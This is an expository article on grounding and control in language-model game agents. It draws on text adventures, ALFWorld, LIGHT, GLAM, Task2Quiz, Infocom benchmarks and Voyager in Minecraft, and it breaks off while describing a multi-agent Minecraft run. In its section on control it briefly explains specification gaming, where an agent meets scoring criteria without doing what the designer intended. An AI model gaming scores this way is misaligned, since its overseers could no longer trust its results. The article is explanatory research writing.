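# Language-model agents in games: grounding and control

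## How a language model plays a game

A large language model is a neural network that learns, from a large amount of text, to predict how a passage continues. On its own it can write about a game but cannot play one, because nothing connects its words to the board or the controls. A game agent combines the model with software that gives it the state of the game and carries out the moves it writes. Researchers have built such agents for text adventures, Minecraft, Pokémon and the board game Diplomacy, and use them to study two problems, grounding and control. Grounding is the match between the model's words and the objects, events and effects of actions in the game. Control is the degree to which people can reliably set, change or limit what the agent does.

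### The loop and the harness

*TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a very simple example of play, the opening of the 1980 text adventure Zork. The game prints a few lines that place the player in a field west of a white house, next to a small mailbox. The player types a command to open the mailbox, and the game prints a reply saying there is a leaflet inside. The player takes the leaflet, the game confirms it, and play continues this way for hundreds of turns.

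In a game agent, a language model takes the player's place. Software copies the text the game prints (the observation) into the model's input along with the task. The model outputs some text, and the software finds a command (the action) in it and passes that to the game. The game's response goes into the model's next input. A trajectory is the record of every observation and action in a run, in order.

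The harness is everything around the model in this loop. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists its jobs, which include deciding what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the agent stores its state and when a run may stop. For games, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents*, single out an interface for perception, a memory and an interface for action. Zork needs almost no perception interface because its output is already in English. For a game on a screen, the harness's designer has to decide whether to give the model the picture, a caption or a list of coordinates, and the choice can make the game much easier or harder. The action interface can also take over much of the work. In one household simulator, when the model gives a single command to go to the microwave, a route planner finds the shortest path and issues every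 step and turn. Because part of the play happens outside the model, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, ask of every system they review what the game or workflow supplies and what remains for the AI.

### The same loop in symbols

Côté and colleagues describe a text game as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of making decisions in sequence with incomplete information. At turn $t$ the game is in a state $s_t$, which specifies the position and condition of every room, object and character. The agent never sees $s_t$, only an observation $o_t$ that depends on the state and the previous command. When the agent issues its next command, the action $a_t$, the game moves to state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action.

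To this Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, add an instruction $g$, which settles what earns a reward. The agent's policy is then the rule that turns what it has seen, and the instruction, into probabilities over actions. Their version uses the current observation only. That is often too little. An agent standing in front of a locked blue chest needs to know whether it passed a blue key ten turns ago, so it is safer to write the policy as

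$$\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g), \qquad h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the history, or in practice as much of the history as the harness keeps. The true state $s_t$ does not appear in the formula at all. Whatever the agent gets right about the game, it has to work out from $h_t$ and from what the model learned in training.

How does a network that predicts text yield probabilities over actions? Carta and colleagues take each command on a list of permitted ones and multiply the probabilities that the model gives to its successive tokens (the word fragments it works with):

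$$P(a \mid p) = \prod_j P(w_j \mid p, w_{<j}),$$

with $p$ the whole input and $w_j$ the tokens of the command. They then rescale the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose the list held just two commands, heating a mug with the stove and heating it with the microwave, and the products came to 0.02 and 0.01. The agent would pick the stove two times in three. The method needs a separate calculation for every command, which is bearable in their small grid world with six commands. It breaks down when nobody can list the options: a classic text adventure accepts any string of characters, recognises very few of them, and changes its state in response to only some of those. The alternative is to let the model write freely and match its text to a command afterwards, with some rule for text that matches nothing.

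Researchers, unlike the agent, can read $s_t$ straight from the program. Information in it that a human player could not see on the screen is called privileged state. In Jericho, a collection of text adventures for research, this includes a tree of all the objects and the simulator's memory. Jericho also provides a hash, a single number that shows whether two states are identical but not how they differ. *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* (2022) notes that Jericho treats access to either the state or the hash as a "handicap", meaning an allowance to the agent. TextWorld, the game generator that Côté and colleagues built, can deliberately add privileged information to the observation, such as the fact that a chest is locked and contains a red apple. An agent that receives this information is playing an easier game, so comparing its score with that of an agent without it is of little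 use. Researchers can still use privileged state to evaluate the agent without causing this problem.

### What grounding means for an agent that acts

The term "grounding" goes back to Harnad (1990), who in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* imagined learning Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains symbols with more symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them means. Somebody with a first language might still manage it, as code-breakers do, by drawing on that language and on experience of the world. Harnad thought the task impossible for somebody with no first language, and he put purely symbolic AI in that position. Defenders of symbolic AI answered that the symbols need only be connected to the world in the right way. Harnad replied that this leaves nearly all of the problem unsolved, because picking out the things that words refer to is the hard part.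 His sketch of a solution started from the senses. Learned detectors would pick out categories by their features, such as those that distinguish a horse from a donkey, and elementary words would name those categories.

How far this applies to language models is disputable. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad was criticizing only symbolic AI, which manipulates symbols by explicit rules, whereas a language model is a neural network. Still, a model that has learned from text alone seems much like the reader of the dictionary.

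People who build agents mostly use a more modest notion of grounding. Alberts (2020), in *Not cheating on the Turing Test*, distinguishes a stronger from a weaker reading of grounding and argues that the stronger one is problematic for AI in both practice and theory. Carta and colleagues use "functional grounding" to mean that an agent's internal processing of symbols can model, predict and control external processes in a particular environment, which may be a simulation with physics unlike ours. Gauthier and Mordatch (2016), in *A Paradigm for Situated and Goal-Driven Language Learning*, go further and say that an agent understands language only when it can use language to reach its goals. The grounding that matters for games is close to functional grounding, and it comes in degrees and is always relative to a particular game.

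A text game connects words only to other words, with none of the sensory input that Harnad's solution called for. Unlike a dictionary, however, it has a state that the model's words do not determine. If the model writes that a mug is hot when it is cold in the game, the mug stays cold, and later turns will go badly because of the error. Researchers can therefore test whether the model's words match the game, whether or not that match explains meaning.

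Text descriptions leave out much of the world, though. Gauthier and Mordatch imagine an agent carrying a box of eggs. It asks for a table, learns that there is one to its left, and puts the box down. The table has a leg missing, and the eggs break. The agent could have asked about the legs, but it could not have asked about every possible problem, such as whether the table was on fire. The eggs broke because the observation omitted the missing leg, and a better understanding of the words would not have prevented this.

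### Playing well and doing as instructed

A skilled policy collects a lot of reward over a run. Control concerns how the policy responds when people change something, most simply the instruction. If $\pi(a \mid h, g)$ is the same for every instruction $g$, the agent may win every game it plays, but instructions have no effect on its actions. An agent can also be controllable in one respect and still be bad at the game, for example if it never opens the fridge after being told to leave it shut, but never finishes the task either.

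A score is enough to measure skill, but measuring control requires running the agent many times in the same situation under different instructions and judging compliance separately from the score. *Learning to Follow Instructions in Text-Based Games* (2022) offers a possible way to judge compliance. It represents the instructions of cooking games in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must come true and in what order, and a program can check such a formula against a trajectory. A score can also be a poor guide to what its designer wanted. Specification gaming is when an agent meets the scoring criteria without doing what the designer intended.

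### Heating a mug

ALFWorld, by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), is a set of household tasks that exists both as a text game and as a 3D simulation called ALFRED. *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning* (2025) describes one of the tasks as "heat a mug and move it to the coffee table". *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) prints a typical prompt, which gives the agent ten commands, including going to an object, taking one, and "heat [object] with [object]". The prompt does not specify which object does the heating.

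Suppose the room has a countertop with a mug on it, a stove, a microwave and a coffee table. The agent can heat the mug and put it on the coffee table with six commands: go to the countertop, take the mug, go to the microwave, heat the mug, go to the coffee table, put the mug down. When a command fails, the game prints "Nothing happens" and gives no reason. The agent can go wrong in four ways.

The agent can misread the observation. For example, it might search the cupboards for a mug that the text lists on the countertop. *AgentSpec* (2026) describes a case from ALFRED in which an agent had already put a pillow where it belonged, but then mistook the pillow it saw for the next one to fetch and kept picking it up and putting it down. Memory also contributed to this failure, because the agent lost track of what it had finished.

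A language model can hold a false belief about the game world, in the thin sense that it acts as if something false were true. *ReflexGrad* (Kadu and Krishnan, 2025) reports a run in which an agent kept trying to heat a tomato on the stove, although ALFWorld accepts only the microwave. Kadu and Krishnan examined 33 tasks that their agent failed with Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, and attributed 21 of the failures to missing knowledge of this sort. A stove does heat a tomato in a real kitchen, so a model can know a lot about kitchens and still be badly grounded in ALFWorld.

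An agent can misunderstand the goal even when it reads every observation correctly and every command works as intended. It might heat the mug and leave it in the microwave, or make coffee. Shridhar and colleagues have some evidence on how much the wording of a goal matters. They trained an agent, BUTLER, on goals from fixed templates, then gave it goals in the words of human annotators. In the 3D simulation, its success rate fell from 10 to 3 percent in unfamiliar rooms and from 19 to 8 percent in familiar ones. BUTLER is much weaker than a current language model, so the drop may not be the same size for current models.

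Last, the agent can issue an action that does not do what it intended. For example, it may write "warm up the mug", which the game does not recognise, or name mug 2 while holding mug 1. In DeliveryBench, another environment in *AgentSpec*, commands need exact parameters, and agents often fail by sending invalid or over-compressed ones. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) also distinguishes actions that contradict the agent's own reasoning from those that fit the reasoning but cause an error when they run.

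These failures are hard to tell apart from the outside, because any of them can leave a cold mug and an agent going in circles, so the labels in published taxonomies need some care. *BenchTrace* (2026), which sorts failures in Jericho, defines a "perception error" as entering the right room and never trying the right action. An agent that read the room correctly but had the wrong goal would get the same label. Replacing one part of the system at a time gives firmer evidence. When Shridhar and colleagues gave BUTLER perfect object detection and perfect movement, its success in unfamiliar rooms rose from 10 to 26 percent. Much of the trouble had therefore come from seeing and moving, but they replaced both parts together, so the share of each is unknown. A third approach uses a probe, a small classifier that learns to read a fact from the network's internal activity.

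*OdysseyArena* (2026) suggests that, at least for one strong model on one benchmark, poor exploration and poor use of feedback cause more failures than an inability to plan. It examined 47 failed runs of Gemini 3 Pro Preview by hand and found an inability to plan in 2 of them. In 38 the agent settled on a poor strategy without exploring enough, in 27 it failed to use information it had already gathered, and in 13 it repeated invalid actions despite explicit negative feedback (a run could count under several headings). On this evidence, listing the six steps for the mug is easier for an agent than noticing that the stove has failed and trying something else.

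### Where people can intervene

Any single means of control is a form of steering, and there are five places to apply one.

- People can change the instruction, for example by adding that only the microwave heats things.
- They can train the model further, as Carta and colleagues did by rewarding it for reaching goals in their grid world.
- They can rebuild the harness, and Kadu and Krishnan raised Qwen-3-8B from 35.1 to 75.4 percent of ALFWorld tasks this way, with extra model calls that revise the agent's written strategy during the run.
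- They can put a filter between model and game that blocks some commands or re-ranks the candidates.
- They can alter the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it runs, by adding a chosen direction to them (activation steering).

These methods are poor substitutes for one another. A filter that blocks the stove keeps the agent away from it but doesn't direct the agent to the microwave. An extra sentence in the instruction can suggest the microwave, but this helps only if the model uses the suggestion.

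### Why researchers use games

Games are useful for studying agents because a program can log every step, rerun the same start with one thing changed, and compare what the agent wrote with the game's true state. Hu and colleagues add that games are safer, cheaper and more reproducible than work in the physical world. TextWorld can also generate an unlimited number of new games, with settings for map size, quest length and number of synonyms. Researchers can therefore train an agent on some games and test it on others. ALFWorld does this on a smaller scale, with 134 test tasks in rooms absent from training.

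Two limits apply to nearly everything that follows. First, the model may already know the game. Players have been publishing maps and solutions for Zork for decades, so a model that goes straight to the mailbox may be repeating one. In a newly generated game, the model can't recall the map or quest, but it may still know the conventions. ALFWorld has been public since 2020, so a recent model may have learned its microwave rule in training. ARC-AGI-3 reduces this problem further by using unfamiliar games without written instructions, so the agent has to discover the rules and the aim for itself. Second, Luo and colleagues warn that doing well in one game doesn't show that a model can transfer its skill to another.

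The other limit is that mistakes in a game have almost no consequences. If the agent delivers a cold mug instead of a hot one, it restarts. Text adventures also reward trying things out, since, as Côté and colleagues observe, a player can't know what is in a box without opening it. Opening every box is good play in Zork, but the same habit could do real damage in a house or on a company's servers, and a game score measures only how well it works in the game.

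## Text adventures: what an agent knows about its world

*Learning to Speak and Act in a Fantasy Text Adventure Game* (Urbanek, Fan and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a model predicts speech and action better when it also receives a description of the surroundings. Researchers at Facebook had crowdworkers write a fantasy world called LIGHT. Each worker received a category of place, such as a graveyard or a bazaar, wrote a description and a backstory, and listed the place's objects, characters and neighbouring places. In further tasks, workers wrote a short persona for each character and noted what a player could do with each object, such as wear it, eat it or put things in it. The finished world had 663 locations, 3,462 objects and 1,755 characters.

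Pairs of people then played characters in these places. On each turn a player could say one thing and do one thing. In one episode a king gives his servant a scepter to polish. The servant puts it in a bucket, takes the crown as well, and drops the crown when a bearskin rug startles him. Actions such as giving and dropping changed the state of the game and worked only if their preconditions were met. Players could also make gestures, such as winking or sulking, that other characters could see but that didn't change the state. Urbanek and colleagues collected 10,777 of these episodes and trained models to predict what a player would say or do next.

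For speech, the model had to pick the player's real line out of 20 candidates. A ranking model built on BERT, an early language model, picked correctly 68.1 percent of the time when it saw only the dialogue. Adding the description of the place raised accuracy to 70.6 percent, adding the character's persona raised it to 73.3 percent, and adding everything raised it to 76.0 percent. Descriptions of the objects made almost no difference. The model also changed its line when the same conversation took place somewhere else. Speaking as a traveller at a fishmonger's stall, it asked whether the other character was shopping for fish. In a desert, it told him that he had come to the wrong place for food.

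The results for actions are much less impressive. The model predicted 39.4 percent of actions from the dialogue alone, 41.2 percent with the place added, and 38.7 percent with the full input. Urbanek and colleagues suspect that the full input was too long for the model to use well. The descriptions may also have added little because the model only had to choose among actions that were possible at that moment. In kinds of places absent from training, such as an underwater city, the model's accuracy on speech dropped from 76.5 to 70.5 percent, while people did slightly better than in the kinds seen in training.

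A model can do well on LIGHT by learning that talk of fish goes with fish stalls. The test ends once the model makes its prediction, so a wrong prediction has no consequences.

### Grounding a model by letting it act

Carta and colleagues put the model in a setting where its words have effects. They attribute language models' lack of functional grounding partly to training, because a model that only predicts the next word never intervenes in anything and so never learns what effects its words would have had.

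In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, a single command takes the agent all the way to the microwave. The agent has to know what kitchens contain and what appliances do, but it never has to steer. (Researchers have since used ALFWorld for experiments on agents' activations too.) Carta and colleagues wanted to study steering, so they instead adapted BabyAI, a grid world, into a text version called BabyAI-Text. The agent gets a description of the objects around it and their distance in steps, and it has six commands: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and toggle.

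Their method, GLAM, uses the language model itself as the policy. The software scores each permitted command by the probabilities the model gives its words, then rescales the scores, as in the example of the stove and the microwave. In practice, the software adds the logarithms of the probabilities, which gives the same policy as multiplying them. The model never writes a command itself. Its input contains the goal, the list of commands, the last three observations and the last two actions.

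Suppose the goal is to go to a red ball, and the ball is straight ahead. The numbers below are invented, each word counts as one token, and the list has only three commands.

| Command | First word | Second word | Product | Sum of logs | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| turn left | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −1.61 | 50% |
| turn right | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.12 | −2.12 | 30% |
| go forward | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 | −2.53 | 20% |

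The model has learned English but gives the wrong command the highest probability. The software draws a command at random with these probabilities, so about one time in five the agent goes forward and gets closer to the ball. The agent receives a reward only when it reaches the goal. A second output, added to the network, learns to estimate the expected reward from the current situation. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, then adjusts the network to make commands that turned out better than the estimate more probable. After many adjustments, the three products might be 0.03, 0.03 and 0.54, which normalize to a policy of 5, 5 and 90 percent.

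PPO changes all of the language model's weights, so what the agent learns about a red ball may carry over to a blue key. Most of the experiments test how far this learning transfers.

Carta and colleagues trained Flan-T5, a model with 780 million parameters (tiny by current standards), for 1.5 million steps on a mixture of tasks: going to an object, picking one up, putting one next to another, doing two things in order, and unlocking a door with the key of the right colour. Each room also held eight irrelevant objects. The agent succeeded in 80 percent of episodes after 250,000 steps and in 90 percent after about 600,000. What Flan-T5 had learned from text evidently helped a lot once the agent could try things out, because a version that kept only the pretrained word embeddings was still below 20 percent at the end of training.

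### New objects, new words

The trained agent did as well as before when the researchers replaced the objects with others whose names had not appeared in its training, such as a tree. With objects that do not exist, such as a "faze dax", its success rate fell by only 13 percent. Carta and colleagues conclude that training had grounded the words for the geometry of the room, such as "in front" and "steps". That seems right, but the result also shows how limited this grounding is. The agent can reach a dax without knowing anything about daxes, because it only has to find the same word in the goal and in the observation and then move according to the spatial words around it.

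Rewording the commands reduced success far more. When the researchers replaced the action names with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", success fell by 87 percent, to 0.12. That was still above the untrained model's 0.01, so a little of the learning had transferred to the synonyms. The drop is less surprising given that GLAM scores each command by the probability the model assigns to its words. Training had raised the probability of the words "go forward", but a synonym is scored on its own words. Carta and colleagues attributed the drop to overfitting on the vocabulary of actions. When they translated the whole environment into French, the agent succeeded in 2 percent of episodes on the simplest task, where random moves succeed in 30 percent.

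The agent also did poorly on new combinations of familiar tasks. It had practised picking up one object and then going to another. When asked to pick up one object and then a second, it succeeded 12 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for random moves. It had never properly learned the two-part tasks in training, so this result is weak evidence about whether it could combine skills it had mastered.

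Carta and colleagues tested whether the agent needed to act to learn all this, or whether examples would have been enough. They trained two copies of the model to imitate recorded play on the task of going to an object. One imitated a scripted bot that never fails, and the other imitated the agent that had learned by reinforcement. The agent trained by acting scored 0.82, and 0.74 with invented words, while the model that imitated the bot scored 0.73 and 0.63. So acting helped, at least on this task. It is harder to claim that acting was necessary, because invented words did not lower the score of the model that imitated the trained agent. That model was a little worse at the task, scoring 0.69 with ordinary words and 0.70 with invented ones, with a margin of error of 0.07 or 0.08.

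### Finishing a task and knowing the place

A success rate shows whether an agent completed a task, such as reaching a ball, but not whether it could say which door was locked or what stood in the corner. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measures task success and knowledge of the world separately, with a method called Task2Quiz. The agent first carries out tasks in a text game and then takes a quiz about the game's world.

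TextWorld generates the benchmark's games, so the complete map, the position of every object and the state of every lock are on record. The benchmark has 30 environments, ranging from three to five rooms in the smallest to 16 to 20 in the largest. The software locks 40 percent of the doors or containers by default, and adds useless keys and other distracting objects.

A single task would take the agent through only part of the map, so the software builds a pool of candidate tasks and works out which rooms and objects each solution involves. It then repeatedly picks the task that adds the most new coverage, weighting objects and interactions more than rooms, until the set covers everything within reach. This produced 224 tasks. Most are short, and the reference solutions average between four and six actions.

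The quiz has 1,967 questions of five kinds: where an object is, whether two rooms connect, in which direction one room lies from another, which key fits which lock, and what state an object is in (locked or open, for instance). A program generates the questions from the recorded facts and marks the answers, so no human or model has to. Each question also has a condition that determines whether the agent can be expected to know the answer. For example, an agent can be expected to know that the apple is in the kitchen only if it has been in the kitchen. If it hasn't, the correct answer is "non-answerable", and the quiz prompt tells the model to give that answer when its record doesn't settle the question.

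Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 and three open-weight models. The table gives the results, in percent, for agents that kept their full history in the model's input.

| Model | Tasks finished | Quiz overall | Location | Connectivity | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8 | 50.2 | 62.5 | 51.7 | 35.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.8 | 54.3 | 68.4 | 59.5 | 27.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2 | 52.4 | 62.9 | 56.4 | 35.7 |
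| Qwen3-32B | 34.4 | 58.6 | 63.4 | 69.9 | 43.7 |

Qwen3-32B finished the fewest tasks but scored highest on the quiz, while GPT-5.1 finished the most tasks but scored lowest. Liu and colleagues conclude that an agent's ability to complete tasks is different from its knowledge of its world.

Qwen's quiz score may not mean that it knew the most, because an agent also gets credit for replying "non-answerable" when it hasn't found the evidence for a question. Suppose two agents take a quiz of 100 questions. The first explores thoroughly and finds the evidence for 90. It gets 50 of these right and replies "non-answerable" to 5 of the other 10, so it scores 55. The second gets stuck near the start and finds the evidence for only 30. It gets 15 of these right and replies "non-answerable" to 45 of the other 70, so it scores 60 despite knowing only 15 facts about the place, compared with the first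 agent's 50.

An appendix suggests that something like this happened. Liu and colleagues separate correct answers about the world from correct replies of "non-answerable". They report that models often got questions about connections and directions right by replying "non-answerable", which was correct because they had not seen enough of the map. Qwen's lead over GPT-5.1 is largest on connectivity, at 18 points. It is less than one point on location, where agents had usually seen the evidence. The reversed ranking is therefore weak evidence that a poor player can have a good picture of its world.

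There is better evidence that an agent can complete its tasks without understanding its environment well. GLM-4.6 finished every task in the easy environments, which have only three to five rooms, but its quiz score was 52 percent overall and changed comparatively little from one level of difficulty to another. The tasks were chosen to cover what the quiz asks about, so an agent that completes them all should have come across most of it.

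### Memory and exploration

Because the full history grows with every turn, developers have built memory systems that store extracts or summaries and fetch them when needed. Liu and colleagues tested three of these, Mem0, LangMem and A-MEM, with each of the open models. All three lowered the share of tasks finished. GLM-4.6 finished 61 percent of tasks with the full history, 51 percent with LangMem, 43 percent with A-MEM and 39 percent with Mem0. The differences were smaller on the quiz, where A-MEM slightly improved the results of DeepSeek and Qwen. Liu and colleagues plausibly suggest that summaries drop small facts, such as which key was on which table, and that text games depend on such facts.

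They also argue that the main obstacle is a reluctance to explore. Agents try to finish the task in few moves, so they don't try to open a box that the task doesn't mention, and they never learn whether it is locked. The low scores on objects' condition fit this, as do the hand-checked failures in *OdysseyArena*, where poor exploration was the most common fault. But leaving a box unexplored shouldn't lower the quiz score, because "non-answerable" then earns full marks. According to the appendix, models did badly on questions about objects' condition both when they had the evidence and when they lacked it. When they lacked it, they must have given definite answers about things they had never tested. This is a separate failure of grounding. More exploration would only partly fix it, because an agent also has to keep track of which of its beliefs come from the game.

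### Twenty-five games from the 1980s

The tasks in Task2Quiz take a handful of actions. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 25 commercial text adventures by Infocom, including the Zork trilogy and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. But a single one of these games can take a person more than 30 hours and hundreds of exact commands.

The harness deliberately has no map, notepad or route planner. On each turn the model gets the entire history of the game, writes a brief reason and issues one command. The history includes these reasons but not any longer chain of thought. The model can also return to any earlier point in the game, as human players do with saved games. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, this made a difference of more than 10 percent after 500 steps, the normal limit of a run.

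Infocom's own scores are a poor measure of how far a player has got, because they often reward exploration: a player can complete *Moonmist* without coming near the maximum score. Phan and colleagues marked the necessary steps towards the end of each game as checkpoints instead. An agent's progress is the highest percentage of checkpoints it reaches at any time in the run, averaged over the 25 games. (They also count harmful acts, in a separate score.)

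Each model played with and without InvisiClues, the official hint booklets. In both conditions, it received the text of the printed material that came in the game's box, which some puzzles require.

| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints | Games finished with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% | 3 |
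| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 3 |

Without hints, none of the 22 models finished a game. With 800 steps instead of 500, GPT-5's score rose only from 37.8 to 41.2 percent. Phan and colleagues call such gains minimal, although the smaller GPT-5 mini improved by a third, from 15.9 to 21.1 percent.

These models date from mid-2025 and much stronger ones have followed, so their absolute scores are a poor guide to what a model can do today. The difference between scores with and without hints is more informative. InvisiClues can be quite direct. A player learns from the hints for the dam in Zork I that a bolt must be turned with the wrench and that the control panel has to be active. A model with that booklet in its input has most of the solution, but it still has to find the wrench, carry it to the dam and keep track of having it. Even with hints, GPT-5 failed to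 finish 20 of the 25 games.

Agents typically make this kind of bookkeeping error. As the history grew past 100,000 tokens, models wrongly treated items as already picked up, or walked in circles. In *Zork I* they gave the Studio as the location of a matchbook they had dropped in the Atlantis Room, even though the correct location was in their input the whole time. In *Wishbringer* most models climbed a cliff and could not get back down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had just taken. The Hugging Face blog post *TextQuests* (2025) also reports that all the frontier models struggled in the maze of *Zork I*. Keeping the full history served agents better than summaries in Task2Quiz, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will find the relevant information.

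An independent test suggests that such results depend a good deal on the choice of game. *Evaluating LLMs Playing Text Adventures*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, counted the early achievements models earned in four other text adventures under a turn limit. Grok 4 earned 86 percent of the achievements in *9:05* and 15 percent in *Lockout*.

Newer models still seem to have trouble learning a game by playing it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had models play the card game *Earthborne Rangers* up to 30 times and encouraged them to take notes and learn from mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve with repetition, and all stayed far below an expert human's 20 points out of 21. The models had the rulebook, a database of the cards and a map, so missing information about the rules or the map can't explain these results.

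### Walkthroughs in the training data

An agent that gets past a puzzle in an Infocom game may have recalled the answer from a published walkthrough. Phan and colleagues do not test for this.

No model finished a game without hints, so none could both recite a complete walkthrough and follow it. A booklet of hints nearly doubled GPT-5's progress, which would not have happened if GPT-5 could already recall the solutions. It may still have remembered some puzzles, but the published scores don't show how much of its 37.8 percent progress without hints came from memory.

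Recall also makes it harder to compare models. Phan and colleagues found that standard models did much better than the "mini" versions from the same companies, and they take this to show that scale matters for exploring. But larger models also memorise more of their training text, so the same gap would appear if they were just remembering more of the walkthroughs. The condition with hints reduces this problem because it gives every model the main solutions, but some of the problem remains because a walkthrough also gives the route from room to room, which the hints mostly leave out.

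A direct test of how much a model's progress comes from memory of the game would use invented names, as with the faze dax. The harness could replace the names of rooms and objects with invented ones in everything the game prints, and restore the original names in every command the model sends. The puzzles would stay the same. If progress collapsed, much of it had probably come from memory. However, some puzzles depend on knowing what an object is, and an invented name would make those harder even for a player with no memory of the game.

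The other remedy is to generate a new game, as Task2Quiz does, but the resulting game is much simpler. Liu and colleagues concede that TextWorld's maps and mechanics are simple compared with those of a commercial game such as Minecraft.

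## Minecraft: acting by writing programs

Minecraft is a game with no fixed storyline, set in a world of blocks. Players dig up blocks, craft tools from them and use the tools to reach better materials, while monsters attack them. The closest thing to an ending is a fight with a boss, the Ender Dragon. The game runs in real time, so the world keeps changing while a language model generates its next action.

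An agent would be far too slow if it had to choose every step and every swing of a pickaxe separately, so many researchers let the model write programs. These programs use Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library for controlling a Minecraft character (a bot). The model writes a short program, for instance to walk to certain coordinates and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks. After the bot runs it, the model receives text with the bot's position, health and inventory, anything the program printed, and any error message. The model then uses this text to write the next program.

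### Programs as actions

In the notation for policies, the action $a_t$ is now a whole program. It can contain loops and conditions, so it can make the bot dig until it has ten cobblestones but run away if its health gets low. While the program runs, it acts as a small policy that reacts to the game without calling the model. This saves a lot of time, but the model may not receive feedback about a problem until the program ends.

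Code also helps with grounding because a program has to be specific enough that a wrong assumption can make it fail. In one example from *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe". Minecraft has acacia wood, but an axe made from it is called a wooden axe. The program stopped with an error because no item had the name GPT-4 had used, and GPT-4 rewrote it to craft a wooden axe. Another time, the bot reported that it could not make a stick because it needed two more planks. ALFWorld would have returned "Nothing happens" for both attempts. The message about the planks came from the harness, because Wang and colleagues had built such explanations into the functions they gave GPT-4 to use.

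Error messages reveal only some mistakes, though. A program can run without errors and still leave the bot with no axe, so someone or something has to check the result.

Models can also build in Minecraft without writing code. In *Large Language Models as Minecraft Agents*, Madge and Poesio (2024) gave models building instructions and asked for a list of blocks with coordinates and colours, which software then placed directly in the world. GPT-4 reached an accuracy of 37.6 percent, compared with 27.1 percent for the baseline from a 2022 competition. When told only to place a block on the ground, it asked what colour the block should be and where it should go. Only a person can supply that sort of correction, because the game has no record of what the person wants, whereas feedback from the game can correct a program that names a non-existent axe.

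### Voyager

The agent Voyager (Wang et al., 2023) learned to play Minecraft by collecting programs that worked. It used GPT-4 without further training and without images, since GPT-4 accepted only text at the time.

Each cycle starts with a call to GPT-4 that proposes a task. The input describes the bot's inventory and surroundings, lists the tasks it has completed or failed, and states the overall aim of discovering as many diverse things as possible. Wang and colleagues call this step the automatic curriculum. Another call writes a program for the task, and its input includes the five most relevant programs from earlier tasks. The bot runs the program, and a separate call, the critic, compares the bot's state with the task, decides whether the task succeeded and, if it didn't, suggests what to change. After four failed rounds, Voyager moves on to another task. A program that passes goes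 into the skill library, where later programs can call it.

The critic could judge only what the text showed. The curriculum prompt ruled out tasks such as placing four torches because the bot's status would not confirm that they were in the right place. When people looked at the screen and acted as the critic, Voyager built a house.

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT, three general agent designs that they had to adapt because none was made for Minecraft. Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the others. The table gives the average number of rounds each method took to reach each level of tool, over three runs. ReAct and Reflexion never made even a wooden tool.

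| Method | Wooden | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 92 ± 72 | 94 ± 72 | 135 ± 103 | never |
| Voyager without skill library | 7 ± 2 | 9 ± 4 | 29 ± 11 | never |
| Voyager | 6 ± 2 | 11 ± 2 | 21 ± 7 | 102 (one run of three) |

The headline figure, that Voyager reached the wooden level 15.3 times faster, is the ratio of 92 to 6. Voyager was clearly much faster, but the exact factor is unreliable because there were only three runs, with a spread of 72. Only one success in three runs supports the claim that the skill library helped to reach diamond tools.

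A second experiment provides better evidence for the library. Wang and colleagues emptied the bot's inventory, put it in a new world and set it four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts, usually within about 20 rounds. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 of 12 but took closer to 30 rounds. AutoGPT went from no successes to 4 when it received Voyager's library. The stored programs were therefore useful to another agent too, but on these tasks they mostly just made Voyager faster.

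The rest of the harness mattered more. When Wang and colleagues replaced the curriculum with a random one, the number of items found fell by 93 percent, since many tasks are impossible if attempted too early. Removing the critic reduced the number by 73 percent. In addition to GPT-4's extensive knowledge of Minecraft, the agent needed a sensible order of tasks and a way to check whether each had succeeded.

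It also got some facts about the game wrong. The curriculum sometimes set a copper sword as a goal, though the game had no copper sword at the time, and the programs tended to use cobblestone as fuel, which doesn't burn. The critic made mistakes too. For example, it did not count spider string in the inventory as evidence that the bot had beaten a spider.

### Four agents and a dragon

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, Google DeepMind, October 2026) reports a run with hardly any of this machinery. Four instances of Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest frontier model, each controlled one player in a randomly generated world on Easy difficulty, with cheat commands disabled.

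One paragraph of the instructions was about the game. The players had to defeat the Ender Dragon, could use "any means" within the rules of survival mode, and could decide how to share the work. The rest were general instructions that the agents also receive in other environments: check the result of each action, build reusable tools, record lessons in memory, report honestly, and pursue the objective rather than exploit flaws in the environment or its evaluation.

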